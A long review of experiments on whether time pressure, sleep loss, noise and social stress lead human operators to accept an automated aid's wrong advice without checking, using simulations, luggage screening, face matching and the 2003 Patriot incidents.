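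They investigated this in the second experiment by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asking what the readings had shown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, distinguish three ways in which someone can come to accept wrong advice. She may leave out part of the check, look at everything but be unable to report what she saw, or know about the contradiction and follow the advice anyway. The 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis divided as follows:

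| What the student did | Number |
|---|---|
| Left some necessary readings unopened | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the readings correctly said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied. It had actually been much lower. By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

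These students may not have taken in the nitrogen reading, or they may have read it correctly and misremembered it after making their decision. Gadala describes earlier experiments in which pilots and students who shut down an engine on false advice later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, although there had been none. People can evidently misremember evidence so that it fits what they did. In the first experiment, the students who caught the error worked more slowly than the others. This finding doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it shows that the students who caught the error responded to the contradiction at the time and that the others, on average, did not.

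Across the two experiments, 29 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened everything they needed. Attentional narrowing could produce errors like those 16, because Easterbrook's hypothesis is about the use of cues, and someone can open a gauge without using it. Similarly, Duehnen and colleagues found that stressed people registered an early letter normally but made less use of it. Stress might therefore make people more likely to open a reading without using it, but it can't be the only cause, since these students did so without any special stressor. They had been trained to click on the readings before confirming a diagnosis, and some of them seem to have kept clicking after they had stopped paying attention to the result.

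### What each explanation predicts

An operator could come to accept a wrong message in several ways. The final action would look the same in each case, but her use of the screens beforehand should differ.

| Explanation | Which sources she opens | How long she spends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs too much time | The message and perhaps the quickest or most useful gauge | Brief looks, longer if the deadline is relaxed |
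| Working memory fails | Both gauges, possibly more than once | Longer or repeated looks as she tries to recover a lost number |
| Attention narrows | The message and alarm, with the lowest-ranked sources dropped first | As long as usual or longer on the message, and no time on the gauges |
| Hypervigilance | A disorderly mixture, including some sources twice | Very brief looks, and an early decision |
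| She looks without taking in the readings | Both gauges, in her usual order | Her usual time, even when the gauges contradict the aid |

Time pressure and narrowing are the easiest explanations to confuse, because either can keep an operator from opening the gauges. A researcher could separate them by giving calm and stressed operators the same generous amount of time. If only the stressed operators fail to open the gauges, the deadline can't be the reason. The researcher could also raise the stakes. An operator who is deciding whether a check is worth the effort should check more when she knows that a needless closure would affect a hospital, whereas one who never thinks of the gauges may not.

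Among operators who open both gauges, it is useful to compare how long they look at readings that contradict the aid with how long they look at readings that agree with it. An operator who is struggling to remember the first reading will probably go back to it, and displaying the two side by side will probably help her. If she has stopped taking in the readings, she will spend her usual few seconds on each, and the side-by-side display may not help.

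## Do people check less when time is short?

A gas operator with less time will probably open fewer screens. That doesn't mean she depends more on her automated aid, because a deadline could make her look at less even without one. To separate these effects, researchers have varied how long people have to decide and, in some experiments, whether they have an aid. People usually check less or make more mistakes when time is short, but results differ on whether they also depend more on the aid.

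### When a deadline improves results

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure helped people. With enough time, people tended to ignore the advice of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, but under time pressure they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

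In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulation of an uncrewed aircraft, using aids of high or low reliability. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when its reliability was low.

A person who relies on a good aid can make fewer errors overall but more of the errors that cross-checking should catch. Suppose the aid is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and a hurried person judging alone is wrong in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about one case. If she follows the aid every time, she cuts her errors from 20 to 5, but she now repeats all 5 of the aid's mistakes instead of one.

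That is worthwhile for someone whose own judgement is poor, as it may be when searching a picture quickly for a target. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure was less beneficial when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people could spot them without help. The gas operator's task is more like the easy one, since two flow gauges would nearly always show whether an alarm was real. But if she doesn't have the twenty seconds she needs to read them, an aid that is right in 99 alarms out of 100 may be the best guide she has.

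People can also learn to follow an aid under time pressure and keep following it when the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was 95% reliable. Those who had been under time pressure in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even when they had enough time to overrule it. They had apparently learned that following the aid worked, since pressure at the moment of decision can't explain what they did in the second session. An operator could form the same habit over several busy nights and keep it on quiet nights.

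However, people who follow an aid more often might still look at the picture as carefully as before, but defer to the aid more readily when unsure. To find out whether they check less, a researcher has to record what they look at.

### Searching luggage against the clock

In two experiments by Dietrich Manzey and Tobias Rieger, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, while others had a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter time made them less accurate with or without it. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report that their participants agreed with many of an AI aid's wrong recommendations.

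In the second experiment, people received the advice after making their own inspection, and the shorter time harmed only those who worked alone. This order may help because the advice can make up for something a person missed without cutting her search short. But the shorter time didn't improve overall performance in either experiment, so neither reproduced the benefit Rice and Keller reported. People with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

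Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, directly recorded how 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags. They showed each image for a fifth of a second and then greyed it out. To see it again, participants had to move a small window over it with the mouse, which uncovered about 6% of the image at a time. One group had 10 seconds per bag to decide whether it contained a gun or a knife, and the other had 5.

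Each participant judged 240 bags, half of them with an aid. A red or green signal showed the aid's result before the image appeared, and a coloured frame repeated it during the search. In every 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so it was right 85% of the time. Participants knew it could make both kinds of mistake.

| | 10 seconds per bag | 5 seconds per bag |
|---|---|---|
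| Correct decisions | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Average time to clear a harmless bag correctly | 6.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Share of a harmless bag's image uncovered per second | 9.3% | 13.8% |

People with a 5-second limit searched about 50% faster but still uncovered less of the harmless bags. When a bag contained a weapon, the time limit made no clear difference to how much they uncovered. This is consistent with people stopping as soon as they find something. To clear a bag, they have to decide when they have searched enough, and a deadline makes them accept a less complete search.

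The extra mistakes were mainly missed weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on harmless ones. Some of the misses may have occurred because people ran out of time, since the researchers had told participants that failing to answer would count as "no weapon".

The aid also shortened the search of harmless bags, but people were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

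### Two separate effects

A deadline and an aid each made people search less, but we can conclude that a deadline makes people rely on the aid only if the aid shortens the search more when time is short. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on the other. The invented figures below show how much of a harmless bag's image people might uncover with and without an interaction.

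| | Without the aid | With the aid | Reduction due to the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 5 seconds, no interaction | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 5 seconds, greater dependence on the aid | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

Rieger and colleagues found no significant interaction between time pressure and the aid in accuracy, response time or the amount of the image uncovered. People searched less under time pressure, but the reduction was about the same with or without the aid, within the limits of what the experiment could detect. This is a serious problem for the idea that short deadlines push people towards the automated output. Combining a deadline with an aid may still be unsafe, because each separately reduces searching, and people with both would be expected to search least.

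The result is limited because each of the two groups compared had fewer than 25 people, and an interaction is usually harder to detect than a simple difference. The researchers also excluded three people from the 5-second group, who had either given no answers or decided without uncovering any of the image in the second half of the experiment. That is reasonable in a study of how people search, but someone who decides without uncovering anything has skipped the check completely. If any of these people were following the aid, excluding them would have hidden cases where people relied on it without checking.

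Results differed somewhat with a more reliable aid. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used the same uncovering method and asked people to find letters in a simulated medical image. People searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid. Time pressure made them worse at telling which images contained a target, but only when they worked without the aid.

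The aid protected people because it was seldom wrong, and Rieger and Manzey infer that they followed it without checking thoroughly. But people working with the aid always did worse than it would have done alone. They apparently checked too little to catch its errors reliably, and they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

If people check less because checking takes too long, a display that explains the advice might help. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. As in the study by Gegoff and colleagues, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions. They had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject the aid's choice, and the display showed more or less of the aid's reasoning.

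The shorter time made participants less accurate in deciding when to accept the advice, and Salatino and colleagues report that participants also detected fewer of the aid's errors. Showing more of the reasoning improved accuracy but didn't offset the harm from time pressure. One likely reason is that a person with 12 seconds has less time to read an explanation.

An aid's explanation also doesn't provide independent evidence for its diagnosis. If the gas operator's aid showed that its diagnosis came from a single pressure sensor, she might realise within a second or two how weak the evidence was. But a detailed account of how the aid interpreted that reading would not show whether the sensor had failed.

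### Deferring after a quick look

Time pressure may also affect how people use advice after they have finished looking. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The faces then disappeared. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their own. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

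| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The advice helped most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds, and they also changed their answers more often in that condition. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but they point out that hurried people had more wrong answers to change. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, people and the system would disagree on about 39% of pairs after 2 seconds and 35% after 10 seconds. Nearly all the changes were towards the system's answer, so people would have adopted it in roughly 45% of disagreements after 2 seconds and 42% after 10. Most of the apparent increase in reliance could therefore come from people disagreeing with the system more often.

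The more important question is whether hurried people accept more wrong advice. Wrong advice from the system cut people's accuracy by 31% of its original level after 10 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 seconds and 44% after 2 seconds. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment was unlikely to settle the question.

People seem to have switched to the system's wrong answer partly because they doubted their own. They switched 33% of the time when they had described their first answer as a guess, compared with 6.7% when they had felt definite. They couldn't recheck the faces, which were no longer on the screen. A gas operator is in a similar position when she has glanced at both gauges, isn't sure what she saw, and has no time to open them again.

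### Pilots and missile planners

The experiment closest to the gas operator's situation may be one with 93 regional airline pilots. Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, gave them six scenarios and let them look up information before diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. Time pressure greatly reduced the amount of information they looked up and the accuracy of their diagnoses. The harm was greater when some of the information conflicted, which is when a thorough search is most useful.

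Whether the first information came from automation made no difference to anything Mosier and colleagues measured, although they had expected it to. Like the luggage experiment, this result suggests that a deadline makes people search less in general, without making them favour automation.

Pilots who looked up less information were also more confident in their diagnoses, though confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Confident pilots may have stopped looking sooner, or those who stopped sooner may have missed information that would have made them doubt their diagnoses. Either way, an operator who skips the gauges may not feel she is taking a risk.

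In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied how often people asked an automated aid for help. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could match them by hand or ask the aid for a plan, which was valid but usually not the best. In one scenario, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with ninety seconds left.

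The odds of calling up the automated plan were twice as high in that scenario, while overall performance didn't change significantly. However, several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. If an aid takes effort to use, people in a hurry may neglect it along with everything else. The gas operator's aid takes no effort because its message is already on the main screen, which may be why the operator keeps using it after they stop checking the gauges.

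Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with or without AI advice, in either 4 or 15 seconds. Neither the time limit nor the advice significantly changed how often they attacked, though the shorter limit and the advice each made them feel slightly less responsible. The researchers analysed the number of attacks, not how often participants agreed with the advice, so the result is weak evidence about dependence on it. Participants could have followed the advice more often without attacking more often if it recommended restraint about as often as attack.

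### Why the results differ

Rieger and colleagues give three reasons why their luggage experiment might not have shown the greater dependence on the aid that Rice and his colleagues found. One is that the earlier experiments had much stricter time limits. A person with almost no time to look at an image can only follow the aid or guess, so she is likely to follow the aid. With five seconds per bag, people in the luggage experiment still had time for a partial search.

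The same time limit can also be strict for one person and generous for another. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* notes that some researchers give everyone the same limit, while others base it on how fast each person works without a deadline. In the luggage experiment, people with 10 seconds averaged 6.5 seconds to clear a harmless bag, so five seconds would have been too short for many of them but probably enough for the fastest.

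The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty matter together because they determine whether the aid does better than the person. In the face experiment, people got about 65% of pairs right by themselves and the system got 92.3% right, so they had a lot to gain by deferring to it. Hua and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment with a face test that people did unexpectedly well on unaided, and the effects of time pressure weren't statistically significant. In the luggage experiment, people got 88.3% right without the aid, slightly better than the aid's 85%. Rieger and colleagues suggest it was sensible for people not to depend on the aid too much.

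That explanation fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second group. The researchers also measured sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes bags with weapons from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they report a weapon. The aid scored 2.59, the 10-second group 2.81 and the 5-second group 1.96. On this measure, the 5-second group would have done better by following the aid, but there was no sign that they relied on it more. They may not have known how they compared with it, since they saw their own scores only after every 60 bags.

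So the evidence fits the limited claim that time pressure makes people depend more on an aid when it is clearly better than what they could manage in the time. This also agrees with the rule that a check is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. But the luggage experiment differed from the earlier ones in the time limit, the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task, so it is unclear which of these mattered most.

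### Why a shorter deadline can't show narrowing

People cope with time pressure in ways that closely resemble attentional narrowing. Boussemart and colleagues list three from earlier research, which are acceleration (working faster), filtering (giving more attention to what seems important) and omission (ignoring some of the information). The people who had 5 seconds to search each bag used acceleration and omission, since they moved faster and uncovered less of the harmless bags.

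The 5-second group may also have filtered, concentrating on the part of the image most likely to contain a weapon. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. The 5-second group was 4.8 points more accurate when a weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, while the 10-second group was equally accurate wherever the weapon was. This resembles Hockey's finding that noise made people favour the lights that came on most often. But Hockey's participants had as much time in noise as in quiet. With only 5 seconds, even a calm person might sensibly start in the most likely quarter and run out of time before reaching the others.

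People also use less information under time pressure when they have no automated aid. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* describes an experiment in which people could use up to four features to reach a decision. The strategy that best matched their choices used all four features without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure, dropping the less informative ones. Easterbrook would have predicted the same pattern from rising arousal, but here a shortage of time is enough to explain it.

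In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, people playing a money-sharing game looked at an average of 2.17 pieces of information when they had more time and 1.39 when they had less. Their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.1, so they looked at slightly more information per second under the tighter limit. The shorter time alone could explain why they looked at less in total, without any narrowing of attention.

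A deadline can also be stressful. In the luggage experiment, the 5-second group rated their frustration about twice as high as the 10-second group. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions. It also reports that time pressure increased reliance in Rice and Keller's experiment by rushing how people processed information. These are two different causes, and people can rush without being afraid.

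To separate the effects of stress from those of having less time, a researcher could give two groups the same 10 seconds per bag, but show one group a prominent countdown and tell them that most people finish in five. That group might still search less only because they had decided to hurry, so the researcher would also need to measure their arousal and see whether they first neglected the parts of the image least likely to contain a target.

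## Do noise, social stress and lost sleep reduce checking?

Loud noise, unfriendly judges and a night without sleep are better suited than a deadline to showing whether strain itself makes people check less, because a deadline also takes away time for checking. Researchers have tested all three on people who work with automated systems or AI advisers. Few of these studies counted checks, though, and in the most thorough experiment that did, tired people checked more than rested ones.

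### How AutoCAMS counts checks

Several of these experiments used AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had students deal with a wrong diagnosis. It models a life-support system whose five subsystems control variables including oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide. The system runs itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. An alarm then comes on, a clock shows how long the fault has lasted, and the operator has to send the matching repair order. The repair takes a minute, during which she controls the affected subsystem by hand. If she sends the wrong order, the alarm stays red and she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until the right repair is done.

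The operator has to click on each reading to see it, so the computer can log every check. From the log, researchers take the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnosis and calculate what share of them she opened before sending her first repair order. They also measure the time between the alarm and that order. The share of readings opened is the more direct measure of cross-checking, since someone can take a long time without looking at anything useful. Neither measure shows whether she took in what she read.

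The operator also records the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirms the connection with the cabin by clicking an icon that appears about twice a minute. These secondary tasks let researchers see what people neglect under strain.

### A night without sleep

The same three researchers used AutoCAMS to study sleep loss in 32 engineering students. The students spent four hours learning to diagnose eight kinds of fault by hand and had to pass a test on another day. Each then worked two sessions a week apart, one starting at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students began with the night session. As in their other work with the simulation, the researchers told everyone to check the aid's diagnoses.

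The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in each session. It made its first error at the end of its last stretch of work in the second session, when it misdiagnosed an additional fault. Because of how the sessions alternated, 16 students met this error by day and the other 16 at night.

| | Day | Night, after more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Needed readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
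| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The first two rows compare the same students when rested and when tired. The share of needed readings they opened rose from 92% when rested to 97% when tired, so the share left unopened fell by more than half, from 8% to 3%. The last row compares two groups of only 16. If the time of day made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but these results show no sign that tired operators rely more on the machine.

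The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis by day had opened, on average, 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven students' checking had also declined over the session. In the researchers' other experiments with this simulation, more than half of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened everything, so unopened readings seem to have contributed more to the errors in this experiment.

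The extra checking at night demanded more of the students, who rated their effort higher than by day and took longer to respond to the connection icon as the night wore on. By day, the aid had let them respond faster. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs had more trouble going back to manual work at night than by day. The students' carbon dioxide recording was no worse at night, so they hadn't given up on everything except the faults.

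### Tired is not the same as frightened

Lost sleep lowers alertness, so this experiment does not directly test the effects of high arousal. The students rated their sleepiness at 4.67 on a seven-point scale at night and 2.44 by day, and they reacted slightly more slowly in a simple test at night. A gas operator who has just read "Leak in section 12" is in a very different state, even if she was drowsy a minute earlier.

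It is hard to judge Easterbrook's hypothesis from this result, because the students were sleepy but also straining to stay awake, which may have partly restored their arousal. Lower arousal should widen the range of cues people use, so the hypothesis could appear to predict the result. But a wider range should also have helped the students with the icon, and they got slower at it.

The researchers suggested that the students knew they were impaired and checked more to compensate, citing other evidence that people take fewer risks when short of sleep. They also thought the students might have clicked on readings to stay awake, in which case the effect would be strongest when there is little else to do. This second explanation is less reassuring for the gas operator, who might open the gauges to stay awake on a quiet night but would no longer have that reason to check them once the alarm had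 woken her up.

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, tried to separate the effect of time of day from that of lost sleep. Forty-nine people used AutoCAMS at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon, without having to stay up all night beforehand. The morning group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often before anything went wrong. They also took more diagnostic steps when the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis than they had for an earlier correct one, while the afternoon group took about the same number for both. This difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

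More checking did not make the morning group more accurate. People's repair orders were right 89% of the time when the advice was correct but only 17% of the time when it was wrong, and the time of day made no clear difference. One possible reason is that people had too little training to know what a flow reading, for example, should be, so opening it didn't help them judge the advice. Clegg and colleagues gave them 30 to 40 minutes of instruction on the simulation, compared with four hours and a test in the sleep-loss experiment.

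In a second task, 47 people tracked a target, managed fuel, answered radio messages and watched for changes in some lights and dials. At five in the morning they did nearly all of this about as well as in the afternoon. The exception was that they noticed a red light 64% of the time instead of 85%, but only when the tracking was hardest. People generally rated monitoring the lights and dials as the least important of the four jobs. In the first task, by contrast, people checked more at that hour.

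### Compensatory control

In 1997 Robert Hockey, the psychologist who studied how noise affects people's priorities, proposed a model called compensatory control that could explain both results. A person under strain notices that her work is getting worse and can respond by trying harder, lowering her standards, or both. She usually protects the task she considers most important, so her main results may look normal while her effort rises, her lesser tasks suffer and she switches to less demanding ways of working.

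Hockey and two colleagues tested this with 16 people who ran a simplified life-support system after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Lost sleep did not harm performance on the main task. It changed people's strategies and impaired their performance on side tasks, but only when the computer scheduled their access to the system, not when they could look at it whenever they liked. This result suggests that the gas operator should find it easier to cope because she can open her gauges at any time.

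The model's prediction about checking depends on how highly the operator ranks it. Suppose that dealing with the valve takes the gas operator 6 units of effort, reading the gauges takes 2 and filling in the log takes 2. Strain raises the effort each job takes by half, to 9, 3 and 3 units, or 15 in all. She raises her own effort from 10 units to 12, which is her limit. If she thinks of the gauges as part of handling the leak, she spends 9 units on the valve and 3 on the gauges, and doesn't fill in the log. If she puts the log first, perhaps because her supervisor reads it every morning, she spends the same 12 units on the log and the valve, and doesn't read the gauges.

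The students in the sleep-loss experiment had good reason to treat checking as part of the main task, because the researchers had told them to check and a wrong repair order would have left them with a red alarm and more manual work. This explains only why they kept checking. To check more, they also had to sense that they were more likely to make mistakes and put some of their extra effort into guarding against them.

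The researchers had also considered the opposite outcome. Accepting the aid's diagnosis saves effort, so a tired operator might do that as one of Hockey's less demanding ways of working. Either result would have fit the model unless someone had established beforehand how high a priority the students gave the check. The same weakness makes arousal-biased competition hard to refute.

Compensatory control also resembles Easterbrook's hypothesis, because in both a person neglects low-priority things first, but the two explain this differently. For Easterbrook, arousal narrows the range of cues a person uses, whether or not she has other work to do. In Hockey's model, she gives something up because she doesn't have enough effort for everything, so taking away the log should leave her enough to check the gauges.

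### Noise and the choice of automation

Juergen Sauer, a psychologist at the University of Fribourg, and his colleagues used noise in two experiments with AutoCAMS. In the first, 60 people trained for four hours and then worked for another four in noise and in quiet. They could choose how much of the work to automate. Some could change the level whenever they wanted, some were prompted to consider a change, and some had to make a choice when asked. All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation in noise.

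This is probably the clearest sign in the AutoCAMS research that a stressor makes people hand work to automation, but people who hand over work may still check it. An operator might let the automation carry out repairs so that she has time to read the gauges. In the sleep-loss experiment, students whose aid made the repairs checked its diagnoses about as much as students whose aid only diagnosed. The noise experiment measured performance, bodily reactions and how people felt, and its results don't establish whether those who chose more automation would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

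The second experiment had 36 participants and compared people who set the level of automation themselves with people whose system changed it for them, either after certain events or when their performance dropped. No arrangement clearly produced better performance. Those who kept control managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Part of an operator's strain may therefore come from the automation itself, which makes it harder to assume that stress comes first and reliance follows.

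### Judges, criticism and exclusion

Social stress comes closer than noise to McGrath's definition of stress, because the person has something to lose. In *Effects of social stress on performance and strain* (Peifer, Sauer and Antoni, 2020), 51 male students worked for two hours on a version of the life-support simulation. Some faced the Trier Social Stress Test, and some worked in 80-decibel noise. Social stress raised the students' cortisol and heart rate but had no overall effect on the strain they reported or on how well they did the main and side tasks.

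This half fits the compensatory control model, since the students kept up their performance but showed some bodily strain. The model also predicts worse performance on the side tasks, which did not occur. Perhaps the students had enough effort in reserve to do everything, but the model is difficult to test if a hidden reserve can always explain such a result.

Thuillard, Audergon and colleagues (2023), in *Human and machine-induced social stress in complex work environments*, predicted in advance that social stress would impair performance on the side tasks but not on the main tasks. Ninety students trained for two and a quarter hours on a newer version of the simulation. In two of the three groups, either a person or the machine then criticised the students' performance and excluded them from a group chat. The stress lasted for the whole session, an advantage over the many studies that test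 people only after the stressor has ended.

The social stressor affected neither the main tasks nor the side tasks, so the more distinctive half of the prediction failed. It also didn't affect the students' mood or self-esteem. Thuillard and colleagues may not have upset them much, and by McGrath's definition, people who feel no worse are probably not under much stress. The students in the earlier study hadn't reported more strain either, although their cortisol and heart rate had risen. Neither study measured how many sources people consulted to verify an aid's diagnosis, so stressed students could have checked less without the results showing it.

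### AI advisers

Two other experiments measured how often stressed people took advice from an AI. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, nearly all of them on active military duty, went through the Trier test or a harmless version of it. Then, on each of 100 trials, they guessed whether the next number in a repeating pattern would be 1, 2 or 3, saw an AI partner's suggestion, and gave a final answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, though the researchers had told participants that both were right about 90% of the time.

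The Trier test raised cortisol and anxiety, so the participants were stressed. The researchers had predicted that stress would make them switch to the AI's answer more often when they disagreed with it, but they switched about as often as the calm group did. Stress did make people rate both partners as more trustworthy, so a questionnaire alone would have misrepresented their behavior.

The paper's abstract says that stress affected reliance on the better AI, but this comes from a separate analysis of the 63 men. Half the participants knew that they would earn 40 cents for each correct answer. Among the men who didn't know this, those under stress relied on the better AI less than the calm ones did, while stress made no clear difference among the rest. This result could easily be due to chance, because it appeared in only one part of the sample after the researchers had divided it twice.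 If it is real, it is evidence against the idea that stress makes people rely more on AI.

The stressed participants who knew about the money also took longer to reject the AI's advice than to accept it, which might mean that they thought harder before overruling it. But they had no way to look for further evidence and could only think about the pattern and remember how well each partner had done. The experiment could therefore measure agreement with advice but not cross-checking.

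*Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) used a gentler stressor. Thirty-six people, in three groups of twelve, read about a situation in the COVID-19 pandemic and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. The severity of the situation differed between groups. They then planned a schedule in quarantine and bought supplies for themselves and for a group, with suggestions from an AI adviser. Those who had imagined the most severe situation rated their trust in the adviser at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the mildest. Stress therefore lowered trust in this study, whereas it had raised trust in the military sample.

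Stress made no significant difference to how often people took the advice. When buying for a group, high-stress participants accepted it in 55% of disagreements and low-stress participants in 30%, but with twelve people in each group, that gap could be chance. Six people in the high-stress group said in interviews that they were more inclined to listen to the adviser when buying for others, some because they felt unsure what most people would need. Their uncertainty resembles the self-doubt that could lead the gas operator to defer to her aid after reading two matching gauges.

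The researchers also measured blood oxygen at nineteen points over the front of the brain. In the high-stress group, nine points showed significant activity when people decided alone and four when they had the adviser. In the low-stress group, the number rose from three alone to seven with the adviser. Yang and colleagues link this difference to the stressed group's lower trust. It might equally mean that stressed people put less thought into the advice, or that the count of significant points is unstable in groups of twelve. The choices had no correct answers, so the study couldn't test whether people would catch the adviser's errors.

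Advice from people gives a similar result. Cingl tested 140 people on a task in which they could learn from others' decisions, immediately before and after an acute stressor or a calm procedure. He expected stress to make them give more weight to those decisions, but found no effect. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* and these two studies used quite different tasks, which makes their agreement more convincing. None of the three supports a general tendency to defer under stress, although the two AI studies were too small to rule out a modest one.

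### The experiment nobody seems to have done

The table sets out what each group of researchers measured when they put people under strain.

| Source of strain | People | What the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 hours awake | 32 | Readings opened | More checking |
| Five in the morning | 49 | Readings opened | More inspections before a fault |
| Noise, first experiment | 60 | Level of automation chosen | Higher levels in noise |
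| Trier test and noise | 51 | Performance, with no count of checks | No overall effect of social stress |
| Criticism and exclusion | 90 | Performance, with no count of checks | No effect |
| Trier test, AI partners | 80 | Agreement with advice | No overall effect |
| Imagined emergency | 36 | Agreement with advice | No significant difference |

Only the first two rows are about checking, and neither of those experiments involved a threat. To test the explanation directly, a researcher would have to frighten people, give them an aid that makes a mistake, and count the independent sources they open. No published experiment appears to have done all three. Keinan threatened students with electric shock and recorded which options they looked at, but gave them no aid. The sleep-loss experiment used an aid that made mistakes and counted the readings participants checked, but they were drowsy rather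 than frightened. The military experiment put participants under real stress and gave them an AI that was often wrong, but they had no sources to open.

*Stressed decision makers and use of decision aids*, a literature review, calls for research on how the stress people feel affects their use of decision aids. *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance*, a student research proposal, proposes recording whether people under stress comply with automation, hesitate and detect its errors. It predicts that stress will increase compliance, especially when people believe that the system is an AI. Those measures would show whether stressed people catch fewer errors, but explaining why would also require counting the sources they opened.

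AutoCAMS would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could threaten half the participants with shock during the simulation, give everyone plenty of time, and have the aid fail after a long run of correct diagnoses. They could also remove the side tasks for some participants. If threatened people skipped readings only when they had side tasks, that would favour compensatory control. If they skipped readings even without side tasks, attentional narrowing would be the better explanation, unless the threat had just made them want to finish sooner. Researchers could prevent this by fixing the session length and letting the shock come at any time, so that working faster would not end the threat.

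The experiment would need to be much larger than the ones described here, because each person can encounter an aid's first mistake only once. In the sleep-loss experiment, 44% of the rested students accepted the wrong diagnosis. If threat raised that to 64%, researchers would need nearly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer people if they counted the readings each person opened over many faults, since every fault adds information about how much that person checks.

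## What do real emergencies show?

Laboratory experiments cannot frighten people as much as a war does, so accidents provide the closest evidence of how operators behave under extreme stress. This evidence includes no calm comparison group or eye-tracking data, and investigators mostly study cases that went wrong. But investigators can often establish what the automation displayed, what else the operators could have consulted, and how much time they had.

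### The Patriot batteries

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three people.

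The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at the battery's crew. They sent the automatic radio challenge known as IFF ("identification friend or foe") and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

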